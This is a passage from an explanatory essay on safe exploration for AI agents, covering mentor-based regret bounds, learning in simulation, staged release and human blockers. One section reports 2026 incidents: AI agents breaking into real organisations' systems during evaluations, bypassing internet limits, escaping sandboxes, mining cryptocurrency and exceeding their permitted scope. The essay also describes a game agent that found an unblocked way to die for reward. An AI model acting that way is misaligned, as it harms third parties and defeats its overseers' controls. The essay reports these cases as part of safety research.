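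Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply where others add. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x_t$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

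$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for this total to approach zero as $T$ grows, which is much harder than making an average approach zero.

### Agents that have to try everything

Requiring less of an agent does not necessarily make it safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from its current situation. An agent permanently trapped by an earlier mistake can meet this requirement, even if all its remaining options are bad. They proved that even this modest goal is dangerous if designers demand it in every computable world, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could calculate.

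Suppose the robot has pressed a certain sequence of buttons in the plant room twenty times and gained nothing. Some computable hospital behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives the maximum reward forever after the twenty-first attempt. An agent with a guarantee for every computable world has to allow for that hospital, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies to the twenty-second attempt, and to every other sequence of actions that the robot keeps getting the chance to perform. If the buttons have at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

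The theorem applies to any event. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually runs out of opportunities to cause it. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunities incapacitation. Even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost most of its freedom to act.

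The proof assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever, though the three existing agents discussed in the paper try everything without this assumption. The theorem concerns the infinite long run, so it doesn't show when the accident would happen. It also doesn't apply if designers are willing to rule out some possible worlds, as any robot maker would be. But it is a good reason not to make "eventually do as well as possible" the goal of safe exploration.

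An agent can also decide to stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can always get a reward of 0.5 per step, or try another action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step. At first, trying that action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt would lower the expected value to less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again. That may be sensible, but the agent will miss the higher reward if it becomes available at step 200.

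Cohen and colleagues' own agent, *Mentee*, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns a probability to each possible world and each possible mentor policy, and estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of handing over control falls to zero over time. Its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

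Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 6.7% of steps. A mentor who knows every trap is a generous assumption. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and they acknowledge that it may still generalise badly when acting for itself and destroy itself as a result.

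### Expecting the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to close this gap by making the agent pessimistic whenever it acts alone. At each step the agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

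$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ contains the models the agent kept, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. The agent asks the mentor when the mentor's policy might earn much more than this worst case, or when every policy has a worst case of zero.

Suppose the office agent is considering emailing a whole project folder to an outsider, which nobody has ever done. The true model of the world has a weight of 70%. A second model, with a weight of 2%, makes the same predictions until somebody sends a folder, after which it predicts zero reward forever. If $\beta$ is 0.99, the agent has to keep the second model, because all the other models together cover only 98%. Any plan that sends a folder then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks, even without a rule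 about folders.

As long as nobody sends a folder, the twin and the other model predict the same results, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If the mentor sends a folder and rewards continue, the agent discards the twin and may send folders itself.

Cohen and Hutter call the resulting theorem "Probably Respecting Precedent". It covers every event that the agent's class of models is rich enough to detect. The chance that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes such an event for the first time is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the twin's initial weight. With a weight of 2%, a $\beta$ of 0.9999 limits the chance to 0.5%. But an agent that considers a vast number of models may give the twin a weight of one in a trillion, and keeping the limit at 0.5% would then require $1-\beta$ to be no more than about $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

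The pessimistic agent matches its mentor's performance in the long run and asks for help less and less often. It can still behave differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward, so the agent comes to favour heads, however pessimistic it is. The more serious drawbacks are that the agent can run only with very simple models and that Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how long it takes to match its mentor.

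Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) achieve a similar effect more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as $-L$. Once it is used to good rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a lot. If a plan has a probability $p$ of leading to $-L$ forever, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its best plan is worth −1 or less. If $L$ is 999, it does so whenever that plan has at least a 0.2% chance of leading to $-L$ forever.

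This agent never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. An event is simple if a short computer program could recognise it, and $L$ has to double for each extra bit in the program. A catastrophe that takes 100 more bits to describe therefore requires an $L$ about $10^{30}$ times larger, and the bound on how often the agent hands control to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$.

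The agent also lets mentors explore at random times, and its performance catches up with the best mentor's on all but a shrinking share of steps. The schedule in the proof reduces the mentors' role slowly. At step one million, the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting a mentor's turn. With a discount of 0.99, each turn lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be acting roughly 70% of the time. Their share would fall to 1% only after more than 100 trillion steps. The performance result also compares the agent, at each step, with a mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so on its own it would not count falling into a trap as a loss.

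Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids harmless novelties along with harmful ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

### Small worlds and similar situations

Kosoy obtained a bound on regret by assuming a much smaller set of possible environments. The agent knows that it is in one of a finite number of Markov decision processes, each with a finite number of states, and it can delegate any action to an advisor. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take that action there. The advisor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then learn to act optimally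 even if its advisor usually doesn't.

This works because the agent can eventually see every state. A deployed robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to decide when an old answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell handle this with an assumption they call *local generalisation*. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, the current situation is $x$ and an earlier one is $x'$, then

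$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $L$ limits how much risk the agent can add by reusing an answer from a situation a given distance away, rather than acting as a penalty as it did before. Suppose a porter told the robot to go through a doorway when the corridor was clear for 5.0 metres, and it is now clear for 4.9. If $L$ is 0.01 per metre, following the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, unlike the engineers who certified the robot's cornering speeds.

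Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The mentor always knows which one it is. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the next.

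Suppose the agent acts for a million steps and asks its mentor 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 of the 10,000 sections never contain a question, and the agent can only guess in those sections. If the situations are spread evenly, about 900,000 steps fall in them. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. These risks add up to 11.25, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

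Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in general that if the share of steps on which an agent asks a question shrinks toward zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest value possible. So in some worlds, the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe.

### When to ask

That example is hard because the mentor's rule can change at any of 10,000 boundaries, and a longer run allows even more. The researchers' positive result therefore limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The policy must belong to a family that the agent knows beforehand and that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a family's complexity is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations that the family can sort into "go" and "wait" in every possible combination. Rules of the form "go if the corridor is clear for at least $c$ metres"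 have a VC dimension of 1. When the researchers use this measure, they also assume that situations don't cluster too tightly around particular points.

The agent runs Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. It occasionally asks the mentor a question at random and reduces the weight of the policies that would have answered wrongly.

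Before acting on the chosen policy's advice, the agent also checks how familiar the situation is. It finds the most similar case in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor recommended the action the policy now advises. If that case is too different from the current one, the agent asks again, follows the answer and stores it. The action has to match because a porter's advice to wait in a similar corridor is no evidence that it is safe to go.

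Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. For a million steps in one dimension with $L = 1$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the agent takes about 100 wrong actions. The threshold is a distance of 0.0001, so each wrong action adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, and the total is 1%. The agent asks about 100,000 questions. If it plans for a billion steps, it uses a stricter threshold, and the total risk falls to 0.1%. The total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

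The guarantee is impressive because the agent never sees a payoff and never learns from a catastrophe. But it depends on how distance is measured, as it did for safe sets. Plaut and colleagues discuss a case in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray grows from 3 to 3.1 millimetres. They argue that a good description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent can do without that description if it has a detector that recognises unfamiliar cases. However, the proof assumes the detector is perfect, and they call building one a major open problem.

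### High reward without resets

A robot that never leaves the pharmacy may avoid catastrophe, but it does nothing useful. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, permanent traps and no resets. It measures regret by comparing the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, so the measure includes the full loss from entering the trap.

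The proof builds on the earlier guarantee by counting any action that puts the agent in worse situations than the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe. In $n$ dimensions, the total added chance of this is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the agent can lose at most $T$ in reward if it happens. Multiplying the two gives a regret bound that grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the bound on the number of questions grows at the same rate. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two papers' bounds are as follows.

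| Goal | Quantity | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe | Added chance of catastrophe | 1% | 52% |
| Avoid catastrophe | Questions to the mentor | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Earn reward as well | Lost reward, out of at most 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Earn reward as well | Questions to the mentor | 32,000 | 534,000 |

The bound allows a loss of 32,000, which could mean that the agent does slightly worse than its mentor throughout, or that it has a 3.2% chance of ruining itself at the first step. In ten dimensions, the bound allows the agent to lose more than half of what it could have earned.

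The figures improve very slowly with time. In one dimension, the bound on questions falls to 1% of steps after 100 million steps, or about three years for a robot that makes one decision a second. In ten dimensions, this takes $10^{44}$ steps. A camera image of a corridor contains far more than ten numbers, so the bound would fall even more slowly for a robot that relies on such images.

These are upper limits for the worst worlds that fit the assumptions, so a real robot might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say progress is slow because the agent's questions must cover the whole space of situations, and they expect that examples collected beforehand would help considerably. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it takes too much computation and assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation. The office agent may not observe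 whether a file has a backup, so it doesn't meet that condition.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or out of their depth

All of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. Suppose the mentor has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step and the agent's regret is 1%. Over 1,000 steps, the mentor has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent has at least an 89% chance. Over 100,000 steps, the mentor's chance falls to about 0.005%, so the agent's regret can be no larger than that even if the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

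The mentor also has to be consistent, because both papers by Plaut and his co-authors assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy. If the day porter and the night porter give different answers about the same doorway, the robot needs to know which shift it is. Fatigue can also change a mentor's answers, but it is harder to include in the robot's input. If the robot makes one decision a second, 32,000 questions in a million steps means answering one about every half minute for more than eleven days.

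These models assume that the agent asks for help, receives the answer and acts within a single step, so they don't cover a mentor who replies slowly while the situation changes. A hospital robot that waits in a doorway for a porter's reply can block an emergency team, but the office agent can usually leave an email unsent until morning. Asking for help therefore suits the office agent better than the robot, which is better suited to safe sets.

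Most of the agents described here ask the mentor to act, not to approve an action, so the mentor needs to know only one safe thing to do. To approve actions reliably, the mentor would have to recognise dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. For example, an employee who would never think of attaching the staff's medical records to a reply might still approve a draft that has them on its fourth page.

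Even that may be too much to assume if the agent hands over late. As Ebtekar and Cohen point out, a mentor inherits whatever the other policies have already done. A person who can safely reorganise a shared drive from scratch may not know what to do if the agent hands over after moving 20,000 of its 40,000 files. The guarantee assumes that the mentor never causes a catastrophe from any such position, which is a much stronger assumption than that the mentor is safe when working alone.

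### When nobody is available to ask

Some agents will have no mentor much of the time. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the agent can instead abstain from acting. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but behaves unpredictably elsewhere. It tries something new only when it can be sure that an error would not be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations not too different from the ones it knows.

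If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the agent achieves sublinear regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible. The guarantee also requires abstaining to be safe, which it may not be for the robot. Only experiments can show whether a language model can learn to recognise when it should ask or stop.

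## Can an agent make its mistakes in simulation instead?

An agent that has nobody to ask might still learn about danger in simulation. The hospital robot can drive down a thousand simulated stairwells without damaging itself or injuring anyone. The proposal is for the agent to make its mistakes there, so that it already knows what to avoid when it starts work.

### Places to practise

A *simulator* is a program that computes the result of each action from rules its designers wrote about floors, wheels and people. In a *learned world model*, a neural network learns those rules from recordings of the real place. Wendl and colleagues trained their race car in a model of this kind.

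An agent can also learn from demonstrations, which greatly reduce how much it has to explore. Suppose a delivery robot passes 20 junctions with three choices at each, which makes about 3.5 billion possible routes. If a porter drives the robot along one good route and the robot then changes its choice at one junction at a time, it has only 40 variations to try.

An agent that only copies its demonstrator needs no exploration, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the agent can do. The agent may also drift half a metre from the porter's path and see views that no recording contains. *Offline reinforcement learning*, which trains on recorded data and rewards, can improve on the porter. But without a simulator, the developers can only check the new policy by running it in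 the real hospital, where it might cause an accident.

For software agents, developers can often copy the workplace itself. OpenAI uses *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can take actions, such as editing a presentation, with limited effects on the outside world. If the office agent wrecked a copy of the shared drive, the developers could replace it with a new copy.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

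A simulator predicts what an action will lead to, but someone still has to decide which results are unacceptable. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), in which a person labels behaviour that the agent has simulated but not carried out. The designers don't have to list the unsafe states, because the person only has to recognise one when they see it.

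The method starts by training a world model on recorded behaviour. A program then uses the model to compose short imagined episodes, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and together they form the *reward model*:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{c} p(c)\,R_c$$

Here $p(c)$ is the networks' average probability for label $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed reward for that label. Suppose the rewards are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. Three networks give an imagined dash through the emergency department's doorway a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of being unsafe, with the remaining probability on good. The average chance of unsafe is 35%, so the predicted reward is $0.65 \times 1 - 0.35 \times 10 = -2.85$. Because the three estimates differ so much, this episode is a useful one to show to a person.

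The program doesn't wait for such episodes to come up by chance. It searches for the episode $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ scores how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the episode has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$.

| The program looks for episodes that | Possible hospital example | What the labels help to correct |
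|---|---|---|
| Divide the networks most | Passing close behind a trolley | Uncertainty about what is unsafe |
| Have the highest predicted reward | Racing through an occupied ward | Rewards for behaviour nobody wants |
| Have the lowest predicted reward | Rolling off the top of the stairs | A shortage of dangerous examples |
| Differ most from earlier episodes | Stopping in the laundry | Gaps in coverage |

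The networks retrain on the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent acts in the real environment only after that. At each step it uses the world model to predict the results of several plans and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task in which an agent had to reach a goal in a square and avoid a trap. In training it started near the goal, and in the test it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only for places the agent had visited, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed about 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, but it reached the goal in only roughly 60% to 80% of tests (Leike and Reddy, 2019, *Learning human objectives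 by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*). In a car-racing game with images as input, ReQueST reached a peak reward of about 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000.

The navigation result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers designed the task as a sanity check and set $\lambda$ to zero, so the program could ask about any point in the square, whether or not the agent could plausibly get there. The "person" was also a program that always knew the right label. The world model learned from random movement, which may itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that one world model can serve many later tasks, and that developers could use safe demonstrations instead of random movement. A hospital would need the demonstrations, because it wouldn't want the robot driving around at random.

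### A test with real people

Rahtz and colleagues replaced both the random movement and the simulated user with human contractors. Their agent saw a 3D arena from its own viewpoint and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the world model learned from recordings of their exploration. Contractors spent another 10 hours on feedback for the reward model. For each imagined clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a reward curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped below zero near the edge.

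The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of these were contractors' own mistakes. When the researchers retrained everything without the recordings that contained a fall, the agent was about as safe as before. This is encouraging because it means people can teach an agent to avoid an edge without anyone going over it.

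In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching them counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, received the maximum reward until the episode ended, and ate hardly any apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, although they touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

Learning from people reduced how much of the reward the researchers had to write by hand, but they still had to write part of it. The curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent that followed them alone would have stood beside one indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for making the apple disappear.

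Rahtz and colleagues describe several limits of the method. It works best when people can see danger approaching. A robot that holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so people have little to mark as "getting dangerous". The robot might practise with plastic cups, if the world model can generalise from plastic to porcelain. Some tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, also have too few experts to supply thousands of safe recordings. Finally, people have to be able to recognise the unsafe states, and they may lose that ability if an agent finds undetectable ways to interfere with its own rewards.

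Both studies also finish training the models before the agent starts work. When the hospital opens a new wing, the robot needs new recordings and perhaps new labels. A continual learner could update its world model from its own experience, but that experience would mostly cover the places it already considers safe.

### What the simulator leaves out

Suppose the night cleaners sometimes run a cable across a corridor and nobody told the people who built the simulator. If the robot meets a cable on one trip in 10,000 and makes 40 delivery trips a day, it will meet one about every 250 days. In the simulator it would never meet one, no matter how many trips were simulated.

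Engineers often vary a simulator at random, changing the grip of the floor, the lighting and the weight of the trolley between runs. A robot that copes with the whole range is more likely to cope with the real floor, even if nobody has measured it. This helps when the simulator has the wrong value for a property such as grip, but not when it leaves out an object. The designers have to think of the cable before the robot can practise avoiding it, and anyone who writes a list of unsafe actions faces the same difficulty.

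A learned world model may do better, since a recording of the corridor will show the cable if it was there that night. But if no robot has ever driven over a cable, the model has no data on what happens next. If it wrongly predicts that the trolley rolls smoothly across, the person watching will label the clip as good. ReQueST's searches can expose errors in the reward model, but people label the future that the world model predicts, so their labels can't correct a wrong but plausible prediction.

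An agent that searches for high rewards can make a simulator's errors worse by exploiting them. If the simulated trolley can pass through the corner of a door frame, the fastest route will go through it. The developers would probably notice that, but they might not notice that the simulated nurses always step aside half a second sooner than real ones do.

A simulator is still a good place to learn about stairwells, walls and other dangers that its designers knew about, because the agent can have those accidents there instead of in the hospital. But it can't provide evidence that the remaining dangers are rare.

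### Tasks that nobody can replay

Some tasks are hard to simulate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that AI systems improve fastest at tasks that are "grindable". For a task to be grindable, a program must be able to check the result, and developers must also be able to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. Coding tasks meet the second condition because a thousand agents can each work on the same problem in an identical copy of the software.

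Patel uses this to explain why agents have been slow to get better at using websites, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build clones of common applications, but this currently takes a lot of labour. He expects AI systems to build good clones eventually, which may remove this obstacle.

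Cloning software won't help an agent learn to build a business, win court cases or get a candidate elected. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the election with one speech changed to see what difference it made. Patel is writing about skill, but the argument applies to safety too, because developers can't replay an election many times to find out which tactics cause lasting damage.

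The safety problem is easier in one respect, because an agent can learn that an action is dangerous without learning how to do the whole job. In a copy of the company's shared drive, the office agent would find out which links break when it moves a folder, since the copied software behaves like the original. A copied email system could also show that a message had gone to the wrong address, but not what a real supplier would do with it. For that, the developers would need a simulated supplier, whose behavior would not fully match a real one's.

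Patel concludes that agents will have to learn on the job, because only deployment can show what people want from them and which mistakes they tend to make. He doesn't rule out the opposing view, which he attributes to the leading laboratories, that training in enough reproducible environments will produce an agent that can handle whatever those environments leave out. If Patel is right, simulation can prepare an agent for real exploration but can't replace it.

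### When practice reaches the real world

Practice in an isolated copy is harmless only while the copy stays isolated. In 2026, several developers reported that theirs had not.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were instructed that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the exercises.

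The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

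Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. Four days later it contacted the affected organisations, except for one that it still had not reached when it published its account. It promised closer monitoring and asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later paused some training as well. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims.

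That assessment seems fair, but the case shows a problem with the whole proposal. If an agent learns that recklessness is harmless in simulation, its safety in the real world depends on its ability to tell the two apart. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation will be just as reckless there. ReQueST is less exposed to this problem because a separate search generates the dangerous episodes, and the acting agent never has to practise them.

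Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a failure during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task without live internet access got around the restriction and sent questions about the task to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. It was the first since the company tightened its controls in response to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

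OpenAI said its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the penalty came only after the act. The company abandoned that model's training, paused training and testing of its most capable models, and added two independent layers of blocking.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test the barriers. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them leave their sandboxes, which the company then repaired. The company also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Such testing strengthens isolation, but it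 does not prove that the next agent will find no weaknesses.

An agent can also do real harm without reaching the outside world, because simulated tasks run on real computers that it can misuse. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent called ROME, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. This set off internal security alarms, and the team responded by adding training examples in which an agent faces a security risk and acts safely.

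Developers sometimes weaken the isolation on purpose. In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. A sealed environment is safer but less realistic, so the agent learns less from it and developers get less information about the agent.

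### Making real mistakes repairable

Since some learning has to happen in the real world, people can try to make real mistakes easier to undo, as simulated ones are. The office agent could reorganise a copy of a project folder, and the company could keep the old version for a few months after switching to the new one.

Like the thirty-day bin for deleted files, a saved copy helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time and nobody has acted on it in the meantime. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Removing the package did not help those systems or the security company whose credentials it had collected.

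*Staged release* limits how far a mistake can spread by giving a change to a few people first. Suppose an update causes the office agent to make a harmful mistake for 1% of its users each week.

| Users in the first week | Expected number harmed | Chance that at least one case appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

A very small trial does little harm but will probably miss a flaw that shows up rarely. Even if 300 runs cause no harm, they only rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate above about 1% per run. When disasters are rare, a trial large enough to reveal the danger may itself cause a disaster.

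Developers can supplement new trials by replaying old failures. When redeploying a model, OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a test covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

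Continual learning makes staging harder. If the agent revises its notes every night, the company is using an untested version each morning. The company could test the new notes with 20 users for a week before giving them to everyone, but the agent would learn more slowly. The company would also have to keep old versions of the notes, so that it could remove a bad lesson as well as repair the damage the lesson caused.

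### An email that has already gone

Email is a hard test for these methods because the company no longer controls a message once it reaches a supplier's server. Leike and Reddy give "writing an embarrassing email to one's boss" as an example of an unsafe state.

Some mistaken emails can be repaired in practice. If the office agent gives a supplier the wrong delivery date, a second email can correct it as long as the supplier hasn't already sent the lorry. Sending a price list to one supplier before sending it to forty limits the damage if the list is wrong, but sending the staff's medical records to even one recipient is a breach.

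The company can delay the irreversible step. It could hold every outgoing message for an hour, during which anyone could cancel it. That helps only if a person or a program checks the message within the hour, and it delays urgent replies. The agent could also send a link to a document instead of attaching it. If the company discovers the mistake before the supplier opens the link, it can withdraw access before anything leaks. Once the supplier has opened it, the company can prevent further downloads but can't recover what the supplier has read or copied.

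Learning from imagined behaviour works better for email than for handling porcelain cups. A draft email is complete but harmless until it is sent, so people can check it for dangers first. A language model could write thousands of hypothetical emails, including deliberately bad ones, and staff could label them without anyone sending anything. The text of an imagined email is also as realistic as that of a real one, whereas a simulated corridor only approximates a real corridor. The agent would learn from the labels about the mistakes staff can recognise, such as wrong attachments, careless phrases and mistaken addresses.

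The labels would be less reliable when the harm depends on facts that aren't in the draft. A spreadsheet of delivery times might look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the supplier also works for a competitor, and the reward model would then learn that sending it was safe. Even with perfect labels, the agent would eventually have to judge a kind of confidential document that none of the practice emails contained.

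## Can an agent learn caution that carries over to new dangers?

An office agent that had learned to be careful with unfamiliar things in general could cope with a kind of confidential document it had never seen. But *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that, without prior knowledge, an agent that learns purely by trial and error avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

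People's judgement, or recordings of earlier accidents, can replace much of an agent's own bad experience. If experience with a similar action is enough for the agent to learn caution, it might also learn about a large danger from a small mishap. Researchers have made more progress in supplying the experience than in getting agents to generalise from it.

### A person blocks first, then a classifier

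Saunders and colleagues tested their method on three Atari video games. In each game they treated some outcome as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause the catastrophe. The system substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. It also recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. A neural network, the *blocker*, was trained on this record to imitate the person's decisions. It then took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

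A blocker does the same job as a shield, but a person only has to recognise when a catastrophe is about to happen, rather than write a rule or a model of the world.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, the agents playing Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

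The Road Runner agent could score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, and the blocker failed to detect the danger in that unusual position. This is a real case of the nearest unblocked strategy, with a learned classifier in place of a written list. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

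The blocker for Pong also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for causing the catastrophe. But that catastrophe was very simple: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In all three games, the agent could avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. A person who must step in hundreds of frames earlier needs to understand the game much better.

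Human labour is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

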